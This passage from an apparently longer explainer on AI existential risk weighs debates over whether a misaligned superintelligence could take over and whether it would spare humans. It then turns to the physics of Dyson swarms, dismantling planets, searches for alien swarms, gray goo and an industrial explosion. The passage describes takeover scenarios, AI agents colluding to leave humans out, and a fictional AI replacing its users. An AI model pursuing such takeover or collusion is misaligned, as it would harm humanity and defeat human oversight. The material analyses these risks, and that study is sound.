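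Yudkowsky answers that commercial pressure selects for persistence. A model that gives up easily can't cure cancer, so its makers will train one that doesn't. He adds that if even one of a machine's hundred jumbled goals is open-ended, so that a little more energy would always serve it a little better, the machine will want all the energy there is. The point about persistence seems right, and the o1 case supports it. The point about a single open-ended goal is more speculative, because it assumes that the machine's other goals don't restrain that one, whereas a person's other goals usually do.

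### Could it win?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. The machine would think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody else has discovered.

Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Developers can protect a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft, laboratories can screen orders for dangerous biological material, and cheap AI monitors can read everything a stronger system writes. Experiments would take time even for a very intelligent system. By then, there may also be billions of capable AI agents, some of which might side with people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents loyal, and that the agents could make a deal among themselves that leaves humans out.

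The risk of a takeover depends heavily on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. If one system goes from harmless to unstoppable in a few weeks, people can learn little from earlier successes at controlling AI. If power grows gradually, there may be a long period in which even an AI with bad goals does better by cooperating, because open revolt would probably fail. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sudden jump. A gradual rise makes a successful takeover less likely but still possible, since AI systems could eventually reach a point where they no longer need to cooperate.

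### The price of the Earth's sunlight

Even if an AI has taken over, people die only if it has no sufficient reason to leave them alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) lists several reasons an utterly indifferent machine would kill everyone. It could burn living matter for energy. The Sun holds far more energy, and if the machine captured most of its light with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star, the Earth would freeze even if nobody intended it. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, which could be a real rival.

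An obvious reply is that space is enormous, so a machine with the whole solar system to use has no need of this planet. The saving can be worked out. Sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere whose radius *d* is the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. The Earth blocks a disc with its own radius *R*, about 6.37 × 10⁶ metres. Its share of the light is therefore

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2\approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

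or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Leaving a gap in the swarm for the Earth would cost the machine that fraction of its income. Keeping only the people would cost far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them need 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output, although growing their food in fields takes a great deal more.

Delay could be the larger loss, because a machine that avoids wrecking the human habitat has to build more slowly at first. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that the delay would probably be under a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. On security, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, argues in a reply to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less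 than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion.

Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. The Earth receives a tiny fraction of the sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but the stranger still shouldn't expect to receive it, because the gift depends on whether Arnault wants to make it and hardly at all on how rich he is.

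An agent that places no value on human survival will not give up even a tiny share of its resources for it. Let *c* be the fraction of everything the AI could have that it would lose by sparing people, and let *k* be the largest fraction it would give up for their survival. It spares them if *k* is greater than *c*, so if *k* is zero, it won't spare them even when *c* is a billionth. Readers have objected that Arnault does give to charity, and that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which people tend to grant more readily than a gift, but neither objection addresses the case where *k* is zero.

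But the size of the solar system does matter, because it lowers the value of *k* needed for people to survive. An AI wouldn't have to like humanity much to spare it. Anyone arguing that everyone would die therefore has to show that the AI's concern for people would be smaller than about a billionth, which is a much stronger claim than that its goals would differ from ours.

### Would a little kindness be enough?

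Christiano thinks the stronger claim is badly supported. Humanity as a whole would spend a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on many things it barely cares about, such as treating fictional characters well or showing respect to gods that hardly anyone believes in. Human preferences are a jumble that includes a weak concern for helpless creatures, and an AI's preferences will probably be a jumble too. It will have learned from human writing, and humans will have been the most important thing in its surroundings. He sees no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident that an AI would lack even a trace of concern for humans.

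Soares partly agrees. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he objects that this something might not be us. People who love nature might, if they had unlimited power, redesign it so that animals no longer suffered, and it would no longer be nature as it was. Similarly, an AI with a slight fondness for human-like things could satisfy it by making better ones, as Mink did when it replaced its users. Soares doesn't count that as survival, and most of the people Mink replaced would not have either.

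A weak preference can also be hostile. When keeping people alive takes almost none of an AI's resources, a slight dislike of them is as decisive as slight goodwill, as Christiano acknowledges. A faint concern for the wrong thing could even bring back the near misses that might be worse than extinction. But developers select for models that appear to care about people, so the traces of preference that training leaves seem more likely to be friendly than hostile. That is a reason to think total indifference less likely than the paperclip story suggests, but not to expect a pleasant life, because an AI that cares only slightly about people would devote very little to them. Redwood Research notes that such an AI might keep people in a shelter while the oceans boil, or only as uploads (minds copied into a computer), which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

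### Why trade offers less protection than it seems to

Some people hope that a machine with no kindness would still profit from keeping humans as trading partners. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose a machine can make 100 parts or do 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can make one part or do one repair. In the time each repair takes, the machine could have made two parts, and the person only one. If the person does ten repairs a day for the machine in exchange for 1.5 parts each, the machine gives up 15 parts instead of the 20 it could have made in the time those repairs would have taken it. The person gets 15 parts instead of the ten they could have made themselves, so both are five parts better off.

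The person also needs land, food and sunlight to stay alive. If the machine could use these to run equipment that makes 1,000 parts a day, it would get five more parts a day by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but 995 more by taking the person's land than by trading. The principle of comparative advantage is true, but it compares trade only with no trade, and it assumes that both sides survive and keep what they own. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell steeply once there were cars, even though a horse can still pull a cart. The horses that remain are mostly there because some people like them.

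So trade in labour protects people only while their work is worth more than their upkeep, or while somebody enforces their property rights. The first condition fails once technology is good enough to build a better worker from the same materials. The second requires a power that the AI can't overrule, and the argument has already assumed that there isn't one.

Other trading partners might give an AI a reason to keep humans alive. An AI that expanded into space could meet aliens who would give it something in return for finding its makers alive, or who would trust it less if it had destroyed them. Some writers also describe acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict the other's reasoning. Redwood Research counts both among the possible reasons for restraint. Soares doesn't rule out that an AI might store human minds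 and sell them to aliens, though he doubts that this is what people have in mind when they ask why it wouldn't leave them alone. Keeping humans alive would take so little of an AI's resources that these ideas can't be dismissed merely for being strange. But nobody knows whether such trading partners exist, and the AI would also have to believe that they do.

### An AI in a hurry

These estimates all assume that the winning AI has no rivals and plenty of time. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. A lone AI would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few days, but an AI at war with an equal could lose a large share of everything, which would make *c* much larger than a billionth. An AI barely strong enough to take over might also kill people because it has no safer way to win, or carry out threats it made to force a surrender.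 He considers both more likely than a wholly indifferent AI killing everyone for resources.

This creates a tension for optimists. A single system can't easily seize power in a world with many evenly matched AIs, which was an objection to the premise that it would win, but AIs would also have to give up the most to spare people in such a world.

Redwood Research estimates how likely people are to survive if AIs with goals their developers never intended take over. It gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, locked in a race or never get round to it. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 68 per cent. After adjusting for stronger motives, and adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively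 want people dead, Redwood arrives at about a 25 per cent chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. One reader who accepted the same framework put the chance of even slight concern at 10 to 15 per cent at most, and with 15 per cent the product falls to 0.12. The reader argued mainly that real concern for actual human beings is difficult to instil, and that developers who had managed it would probably have prevented the takeover as well. This is a persuasive argument against developers instilling concern deliberately, but Christiano's case rests on concern that arises without anyone intending it.

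## Taking planets apart for matter and energy

Omohundro's chess robot collects matter and energy because both help it play better chess. Physics limits how much it could collect and how fast. Taking a planet apart is possible in principle but slow, mostly because of heat, while capturing a star's light could be much quicker.

### Why a mind would want a planet

Almost any difficult goal requires thought, which uses matter and energy. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, argues that a growing civilisation needs ever more computing, and that competition for scarce resources pushes it to expand until it reaches a physical limit. A machine with no competitors might still expand if its goal is open-ended.

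Matter is useful because memory and processors consist of atoms. Sandberg cites an estimate of about ten atoms per stored bit for a molecular computer. Energy is necessary because erasing information produces heat. Before a computer resets a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The computer has become slightly more orderly, so the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear somewhere else. The smallest amount of energy that the computer must give off as heat, called the Landauer limit, is

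$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. This is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and a hundredth of that at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space. A very large mind would therefore like to be cold.

A reversible computer, which never erases anything and could run backwards from its answer to its starting point, would escape the limit. But correcting errors erases information, and a mind that takes in information from the outside world must eventually discard some of it. Sandberg concludes that large minds would still need energy, though perhaps not very much.

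*Computronium* is matter arranged to compute as much as physics allows. A *Jupiter brain* is a single planet-sized mass of it. Sandberg sketches one called Zeus, a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Light travels from its centre to its surface in 0.03 seconds, so its parts can work together closely. At 4 kelvin, Zeus can radiate only ten billion watts of heat, about the output of ten large power stations, which limits it to 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second.

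A *Dyson swarm* instead spreads the computer around a star to use its light. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) traces the idea of surrounding a star to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), by the physicist Freeman Dyson, examined whether this was physically feasible. An industry that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would require about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun gives off in 800 years. Jupiter's matter could then form a shell two or three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Dyson thought that people or aliens could live in it.

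A rigid shell around a star would break under its own stresses or drift into it. Dyson soon told his critics that he had been thinking of a swarm of separate collectors in orbit, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recounts. Many people still call any such arrangement a Dyson sphere.

Sandberg's version, Uranos, is a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. He estimates that it could perform 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures a second, which is probably too low. He assumes that it turns 30 per cent of sunlight into usable power, but gives that power as 3 × 10²⁵ watts, when 30 per cent of the Sun's output is nearly four times as much. Either figure is more than ten trillion times the figure for Zeus. But a message between distant parts of Uranos takes eleven minutes on average.

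A *Matrioshka brain* is a set of such swarms, nested like Russian dolls. Bradbury (1999) coined the name and explained the design in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message to a mailing list. The innermost shell absorbs sunlight, computes with it and gives off the same amount of energy as heat, at a lower temperature than the light it received. The next shell runs on that heat and gives it off at a still lower temperature. Each shell uses whatever form of computronium works best at its temperature. Bradbury thought this design could use 80 to 90 per cent of a star's energy, against about 30 per cent for a single shell, and that the whole brain would have at least 10¹⁵ times the thinking capacity of humanity. In his longer manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), he advised people to cite it "only if you can convince yourself of its accuracy".

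The outer shells need the most material because they are the coolest. A surface at half the temperature radiates a sixteenth as much per square metre, so it must be sixteen times larger to shed the same heat. *Reversible computing & MBrains*, another message on the subject, describes shells that need more and more radiator material until the last one is barely warmer than the space around it.

### Does the figure in *Accelerando* work?

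In Stross's *Accelerando*, where machines convert the planets into computronium, one figure for computing power is 10⁴² MIPS. A MIPS is a million instructions per second, so this is 10⁴⁸ instructions per second. The Sun's whole output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and at 300 kelvin the Landauer limit allows

$$\frac{3.8\times 10^{26}}{2.9\times 10^{-21}} \approx 1.3\times 10^{47}$$

erasures a second. If each instruction erases a single bit, the novel's figure is about eight times too high.

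Cold shells could make up the difference. At 40 kelvin, the same sunlight could power 10⁴⁸ bit erasures a second. To radiate all of the Sun's power at that temperature, a shell would have to be about 97 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, or three times as far as Neptune. Building one that large would be difficult but not impossible for machines that had already dismantled the planets.

But an ordinary instruction can overwrite a 64-bit number. At 64 erasures per instruction, even a shell at 3 kelvin would fall short of the figure by a factor of about five, and only largely reversible computers could reach it. The figure is therefore too high for ordinary computers running on sunlight, but it doesn't break any law of physics.

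### Thirty-one years to dismantle Mercury

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the best-known plan for building a swarm. They wanted to know how soon a civilisation could start colonising other galaxies. This would take a great deal of power, which they proposed getting from a swarm made out of Mercury. The planet is close to the Sun and rich in metal, and it has almost no atmosphere. They assumed that machines could do the work without people.

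If half of Mercury's mass went into reflectors at Mercury's own distance from the Sun, it would cover the whole sphere with 3.92 kg per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron. The plan reaches that point through a loop:

1. Machines lay one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. A third of it becomes usable power, which gives 3 gigawatts.
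2. A tenth of that power throws material into space, probably with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and refining, or is lost. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape, so the launchers lift around 33 kg a second.
3. Half of the material is good enough for collectors.
4. Other machines take five years to turn it into collectors and put them in the right orbits. The collectors beam their power back to Mercury, and the launchers speed up.

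On these figures, five years of launches from the first square kilometre supply enough material for about 670 square kilometres of collectors. Repeating that 670-fold increase six times would produce more than enough collectors to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. They add that the details matter little, because growth is exponential and a few rounds are enough as long as each round of collectors makes a larger round possible.

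The Sun provides ample energy for dismantling Mercury. The planet's gravitational binding energy, the work needed to pull its matter apart against its own gravity, is 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. Even if only a thirtieth of the sunlight (a tenth of a third) went into lifting matter, a finished swarm would supply that energy in less than two days. Nearly all of the 31 years is spent building the swarm.

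Some of the assumptions are optimistic. Smith points out that iron makes up only about 1 per cent of Mercury's crust, because most of the planet's iron is in the core. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that the first collectors may need other materials, and silicon and aluminium are plentiful on the surface. Their assumption that a factory could build every part of itself, including its electronics, is more optimistic still. They defend it with the example of a one-gram acorn, which grows into a tree that runs on sunlight and makes more acorns.

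### The heat problem

The more serious objection concerns the last few years. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay about the plan, asks what happens to a small planet when a large share of the Sun's power arrives there. Whatever part of that power becomes heat has to leave by radiation. A surface of area *A* that radiates perfectly and gives off power *P* settles at a temperature of

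$$T=\left(\frac{P}{\sigma A}\right)^{1/4}$$

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Mercury's area is 7.4 × 10¹³ square metres. If all of the Sun's output turned to heat there, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, some seventeen times hotter than the surface of the Sun. The launchers would be plasma, and so would the ground under them.

Under the plan, the power never quite reaches that level, and some of it leaves with the launched material. But temperature varies with the fourth root of the heat, so even cutting the heat to a thousandth lowers the temperature only to about 17,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant known materials melt at around 4,000 kelvin, while rock and iron melt at around 2,000 and boil at around 3,000.

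One can therefore fix the highest temperature the equipment can stand and calculate how long dismantling Mercury would take, rather than how hot the planet would get. The essay assumes that every joule of lifting produces a joule of waste heat. The table applies that assumption to Mercury and, for comparison, the Earth.

| Highest surface temperature | Time for Mercury | Time for the Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
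| 4,000 K | 53 years | 1,100 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 3,400 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 17,000 years |
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 270,000 years |

Keeping the machinery solid therefore lengthens the dismantling of Mercury from decades to centuries, unless the machinery can work on boiling ground at the very top of the range. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, each time in the table could be up to nine times as long, because they use only a tenth of the power for lifting and the waste heat could be up to nine times the work.

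Sandberg has answered several critics of the plan. One objected that sunlight could never deliver enough power to Mercury, because mirrors can't make anything hotter than the Sun's surface, however many there are. That limit does apply to mirrors, but Sandberg replied that the collectors turn sunlight into electricity and transmit it as microwaves. They avoid the limit by releasing part of the energy as heat elsewhere.

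He conceded more on waste heat, agreeing that it could slow mining that is too concentrated. He now prefers much lighter collectors, foils so thin that the pressure of sunlight can hold them up against the Sun's gravity. The largest asteroids would provide enough material for these, so Mercury would not have to be taken apart. Mining in many places in the asteroid belt would also spread out the heat. He worries more about management, because somebody has to work out how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment.

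Armstrong and Sandberg suggested a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Ignoring the struts, an iron film of that thickness surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg, a thousandth of Mercury's mass and about 14 per cent of the asteroid belt's. Small bodies are much easier to take apart than large ones. At a given density, binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius, while the surface that radiates heat grows only with the square. The time needed to take a body apart at a fixed temperature therefore grows with the cube of its radius, so an asteroid a tenth as wide as Mercury would take a thousandth as long.

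The heat objection is therefore strong against dismantling Mercury in 31 years, but much weaker against building a swarm within decades. A machine that needed only sunlight would have little reason to demolish a planet.

### Taking the Earth apart

The Earth's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity, is about 2.5 × 10³² joules, roughly 140 times Mercury's. The Sun gives off that much in 7.6 days, so a writer who considers only the energy supply can have a superintelligence dismantle the Earth in about a week. But if the Sun's whole output were delivered to the Earth as heat, it would raise the surface to about 60,000 kelvin.

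If the surface has to stay at 3,000 kelvin, it can radiate about 2.3 × 10²¹ watts. With one joule of waste heat per joule of lifting, the work can go no faster than that either, so the job takes

$$\frac{2.5\times 10^{32}\ \text{J}}{2.3\times 10^{21}\ \text{W}} \approx 1.1\times 10^{11}\ \text{s}$$

or roughly 3,000 years. This calculation assumes that the planet radiates only from its own surface, that the surface keeps its present area and that the machines remove everything down to the centre. A real planet would shrink as it lost mass. For a planet of even density, the shrinking makes the job five-thirds as long.

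Other assumptions could prove wrong in ways that speed up the work. If the launchers wasted only a tenth of a joule for each joule of lifting, the time would fall from 3,400 years to 340. Radiators with ten times the Earth's surface area would cut it by another factor of ten. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests resting them on orbital rings, bands of material that circle a planet fast enough to hold up a stationary platform. It also describes scoops, heavy satellites that swoop low, catch rock thrown a few hundred metres up and carry it away. The heat of the collision goes into the satellite, which can cool down in space. Explosives could also blow off large amounts of rock in bursts, with the planet cooling between explosions, since no equipment would have to survive on the ground.

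Each of these ideas would need machines that nobody knows how to build. Together they could perhaps cut the time to centuries or decades. Finishing in a week would require almost all of the waste heat to go somewhere other than the Earth.

A machine might also leave the Earth until late, because lifting the average kilogram out of it takes about 42 megajoules, against 5.5 for Mercury and far less for an asteroid. Sandberg estimates that the solar system holds about 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg of matter outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium, and the Earth makes up about 3.5 per cent of that. A machine that needed matter for memory or paperclips would still eventually have a use for the Earth's share, while one that needed only power would not.

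People need the surface to stay close to its present temperature, so they would be dead long before the machines had removed any noticeable part of the planet.

### Looking for somebody else's swarm

If machines can do this here, they could have done it elsewhere. Dyson wrote his paper to propose a search for such structures. A swarm must radiate the energy it absorbs, so a covered star should be dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. A shell at 200 to 300 kelvin would shine most strongly at wavelengths of around 10 microns. Astronomers could detect one even if its builders had no wish to communicate or were no longer alive.

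Dust is the main difficulty because, like a Dyson sphere, it absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, used data from an infrared satellite that had scanned 96 per cent of the sky in 1983 and recorded 250,000 sources. From about 11,000 sources with usable spectra, he kept those with temperatures between 100 and 600 kelvin and excluded known types of dusty star. Very few candidates were left, and all were ambiguous. The instrument could have detected a complete sphere around a star as bright as the Sun out to about 1,000 light years, a region containing around a million Sun-like stars.

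Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, also looks for partial swarms. In *Project Hephaistos II*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars in three surveys that together covered visible and infrared light. Seven stars gave off more infrared than expected, with no obvious natural cause. All seven were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and lay within about 1,000 light years of Earth. The models that best matched the data had swarms covering 7 to 17 per cent of each star, at temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin.

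In *Project Hephaistos III*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) then found that the stars themselves had normal masses, sizes and compositions. Those with spectra also lacked the signs of youth that usually accompany a thick disc of dust. That removed one natural explanation but did not make an artificial one much more likely, because the infrared light might not have come from the stars at all.

The survey that supplied the infrared data blurs together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can look like part of it. Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven, labelled A, B and G. Red dwarfs seldom give off steady, detectable radio waves, while galaxies with active black holes often do.

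James Webb Space Telescope observations in 2025 settled two more cases, candidates D and E. *Project Hephaistos IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A swarm at the fitted temperature would look less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, far too small for the telescope to separate from its star. For candidate D, the star supplied about 80 per cent of the light at 5.6 microns but only about 2 per cent at 15 microns, where the suspicious excess was, and the galaxy supplied the rest.

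*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checked nine stars, including six of the original seven, against older images. It found clear evidence of contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E and F. It found no obvious sign for D, which the Webb telescope has shown to be contaminated, so a clean result from older images is only weak evidence that a star is uncontaminated. Some of the seven still lack a confirmed explanation, but background galaxies have explained every candidate observed closely enough to decide.

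### Searching whole galaxies

A machine that kept expanding would spread beyond one star. The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) therefore looks for galaxies in which swarms have captured a large share of the starlight. Its 2015 search covered about 100,000 galaxies and other extended sources. The search relied on infrared colours, which cannot easily distinguish swarms from dust. It could rule out only swarms that captured more than about 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's light.

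Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, used a smaller sample to get more precise results. They modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 nearby galaxies, using brightness measurements in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm has to dim the starlight by exactly as much energy as it adds in the infrared, and the team could check for this balance by modelling the whole spectrum. To test the method, they made 1,419 spectra from those of the real galaxies, most with an artificial swarm added, and tried to recover the swarms. In galaxies that form few new stars, the method could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight.

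None of the 129 galaxies fitted better with a swarm than without one. In the quiet galaxies without a dominant black hole, the typical upper limit was below 0.3 per cent of the starlight. Across all galaxies, the team concludes with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent have swarms capturing a quarter of the light. The size of the sample largely sets that bound. If 2.3 per cent of galaxies had such swarms and the method caught every one, the chance of finding none among 129 would be

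$$(1-0.023)^{129}\approx 0.05$$

Searches of larger samples have used weaker tests. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search of about three million galaxies that found none completely hidden behind cold screens, but it would have missed partial or warmer swarms. A 2026 search set low upper limits on waste heat in about 20,000 galaxies. However, it first removed every galaxy whose colours resembled those of a bright black hole or a burst of star formation, which could have excluded galaxies full of swarms because they could have similar colours.

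### What an empty sky implies

The Fermi question is why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many stars. Armstrong and Sandberg make it harder to answer by calculating how quickly a civilisation could launch probes to other galaxies. Six hours of a finished swarm's power would send two probes to each of about 760 million galaxies at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival. If the machine weighed 500 tons, the launches would take 11,400 years of power, which is still a short time on a cosmic scale.

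If a civilisation here could send probes to other galaxies, others could have done so earlier. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. Any explanation for the absence of signs of other civilisations has to cover millions of galaxies, not just this one. Even if most civilisations preferred to stay at home, one dissenting group with a little spare energy could send the probes.

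The searches count against the combined claim that intelligent life is common and that it usually leads to machines that spread widely and use most of the starlight they find. They don't show which part of the claim is wrong, because if intelligent life almost never arises, the sky would look just as empty even if every civilisation built a paperclip maximiser.

An AI that killed its makers would help to explain the silence only if it then stopped expanding. One that killed them for their resources would go on to collect more, and its swarms would be as visible as its makers' would have been. Armstrong and Sandberg also doubt that dangerous technology always kills its inventors before they launch their first probes, since the launch could come as little as a few decades after they acquire the technology.

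Expanding machines could also exist without being detected. Curtis and colleagues' limits apply to swarms warmer than about 100 kelvin, and a mind that wanted to compute with less energy would have a reason to run colder. Armstrong and Sandberg add that nobody would notice a single swarm in a distant galaxy. A civilisation could also claim a galaxy and leave most of it alone, because probes sent directly to every destination would go through only two or three generations and have little time to evolve into something that consumes everything in its path.

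Machines that wipe out every young civilisation they reach can't have reached the Earth, because people are still here. Armstrong and Sandberg count this against the idea that such machines are common, since sending probes almost everywhere would take few resources and the Earth is not in an unusual place. But people could only observe this from somewhere the machines had missed or not yet reached, so their survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They would also see fast machines coming only near the end of the journey. If machines set out at 99 per cent of the speed of light from a galaxy 100 million light years away, they would arrive only about a million years after the light from their departure.

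## What fast machine industry would do to the surface of the Earth

Taking the Earth apart would probably take centuries, but the side effects of production could kill people much sooner. People need a narrow range of temperatures, farmland and many other living things, and machines that doubled often enough would damage all of these within years. In the older of two detailed scenarios, microscopic machines eat the living world. In the newer one, ordinary factories build more factories. Waste heat limits both, and in the second it is also one of the main dangers.

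### Gray goo

*Gray goo* is the name for runaway self-replicating microscopic machines that consume living matter. Drexler introduced the term in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He meant that replicators could outcompete every living thing and still be less inspiring than crabgrass; the name has little to do with colour or texture.

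Bear's *Blood Music* came out a year earlier. Its main character, Vergil Ulam, works for a biotechnology company and turns his own white blood cells into thinking computers. When the company orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out. The cells multiply, rebuild his body and then absorb most of the people and other living things in North America. Unlike Drexler's replicators, the cells are intelligent, and they preserve the minds of the people they dissolve.

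The first careful calculation came from Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" means eating the ecosystem. Freitas started with a single replicator of about 70 million atoms, with a mass *M*₀ of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. If nothing slows it down, the total mass after time *t* is

$$M(t)=M_0\,e^{t/\tau}$$

where τ is the time a replicator needs to build its own mass. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon, and turning all of it into replicators takes about 76τ. Freitas thought 100 seconds was a plausible minimum for τ, so the whole biosphere would be gone in about two hours.

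Several things would slow the replicators down. A 10-metre-per-second wind would take nearly a month to spread them across the planet from one release site, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Some of the designs Freitas considered need far more sulphur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Heat is a much stricter limit on how fast replicators could convert the biosphere. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicator releases about 100 megajoules. Converting a biosphere of 5 × 10¹⁵ kg would therefore release 5 × 10²³ joules, and the faster the replicators release it, the hotter the planet gets. If they keep the warming to about 4°C, the conversion takes about 20 months and gives off about 10¹⁶ watts, nearly 500 times as much power as humanity uses.

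### Why 20 months is not a safe estimate

The goo would need the full 20 months only if it had to avoid showing up in temperature records. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, found this requirement absurd, since people would notice the loss of New York regardless of temperature. If the average temperature can rise to 300 kelvin (27°C), Freitas's own figure falls to seven months. If the goo only has to avoid boiling the water in its food, the last doubling takes about two weeks.

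Finney also doubted the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Plants use only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and at 10 megajoules per kilogram the estimate of seven months would fall to about three weeks.

In *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) made what seems to be the best objection, which is that killing the biosphere takes far less energy than converting it. A replicator could turn a tenth of the local living matter into copies of itself and cut up the rest to digest later. This would release about a tenth of the heat before everything was dead, so the destruction could happen about ten times faster. The replicators may not need to convert even a tenth, because a disease can kill an animal while converting very little of it.

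Freitas thought vigilant monitoring would catch an outbreak early enough for defenders to act. McCluskey answered that people often detect wildfires, epidemics and invasions early and still fail to stop them. In one defence Freitas sketched, about 10²¹ microscopic robots would inspect every animal and plant cell on Earth once a year. Finney pointed out that this defence requires far more advanced technology than the goo it is supposed to stop.

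Drexler later backed away from the scenario, and in 2004 he said he wished he had never used the term. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published that year, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A desktop factory of specialised machines fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient, and it couldn't escape and feed itself. This is a good reason to expect no accident, and Freitas had also thought an accident very unlikely. It is less reassuring about a government or hostile AI that builds free-living replicators on purpose.

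### Factories that build factories

A machine economy doesn't need to eat forests to grow very quickly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes what might follow once AI can do most human thinking. The *industrial explosion* is very fast growth of physical production once automated factories build more automated factories. They expect it to start later than an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first, because a company can copy a trained model at once but has to build every robot. They divide it into three stages:

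1. AI directs human workers. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and former office workers might double the manual workforce. Together these would raise output about tenfold, once.
2. Robots replace the workers, so factories can make more factories without people. At first the number of robots might double in about a year. The growth rate itself might double after every one to five doublings, as robots get cheaper to make.
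3. Very small machines build things atom by atom. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

They call this a rough research note, and the biological comparison in the last stage is especially loose. The estimate for the second stage now has better support. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asked how fast all these industries could grow together if robots and computers did the work and all spare output went into expansion.

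The idea is simple for a single industry. Suppose $100 of machinery makes $80 of new machinery a year after paying for materials, and $10 of that replaces what wears out. The stock can then grow by 70 per cent a year, compounding continuously, and it doubles in about a year. For many industries the condition is

$$g\,Bx=(I-A-D)\,x$$

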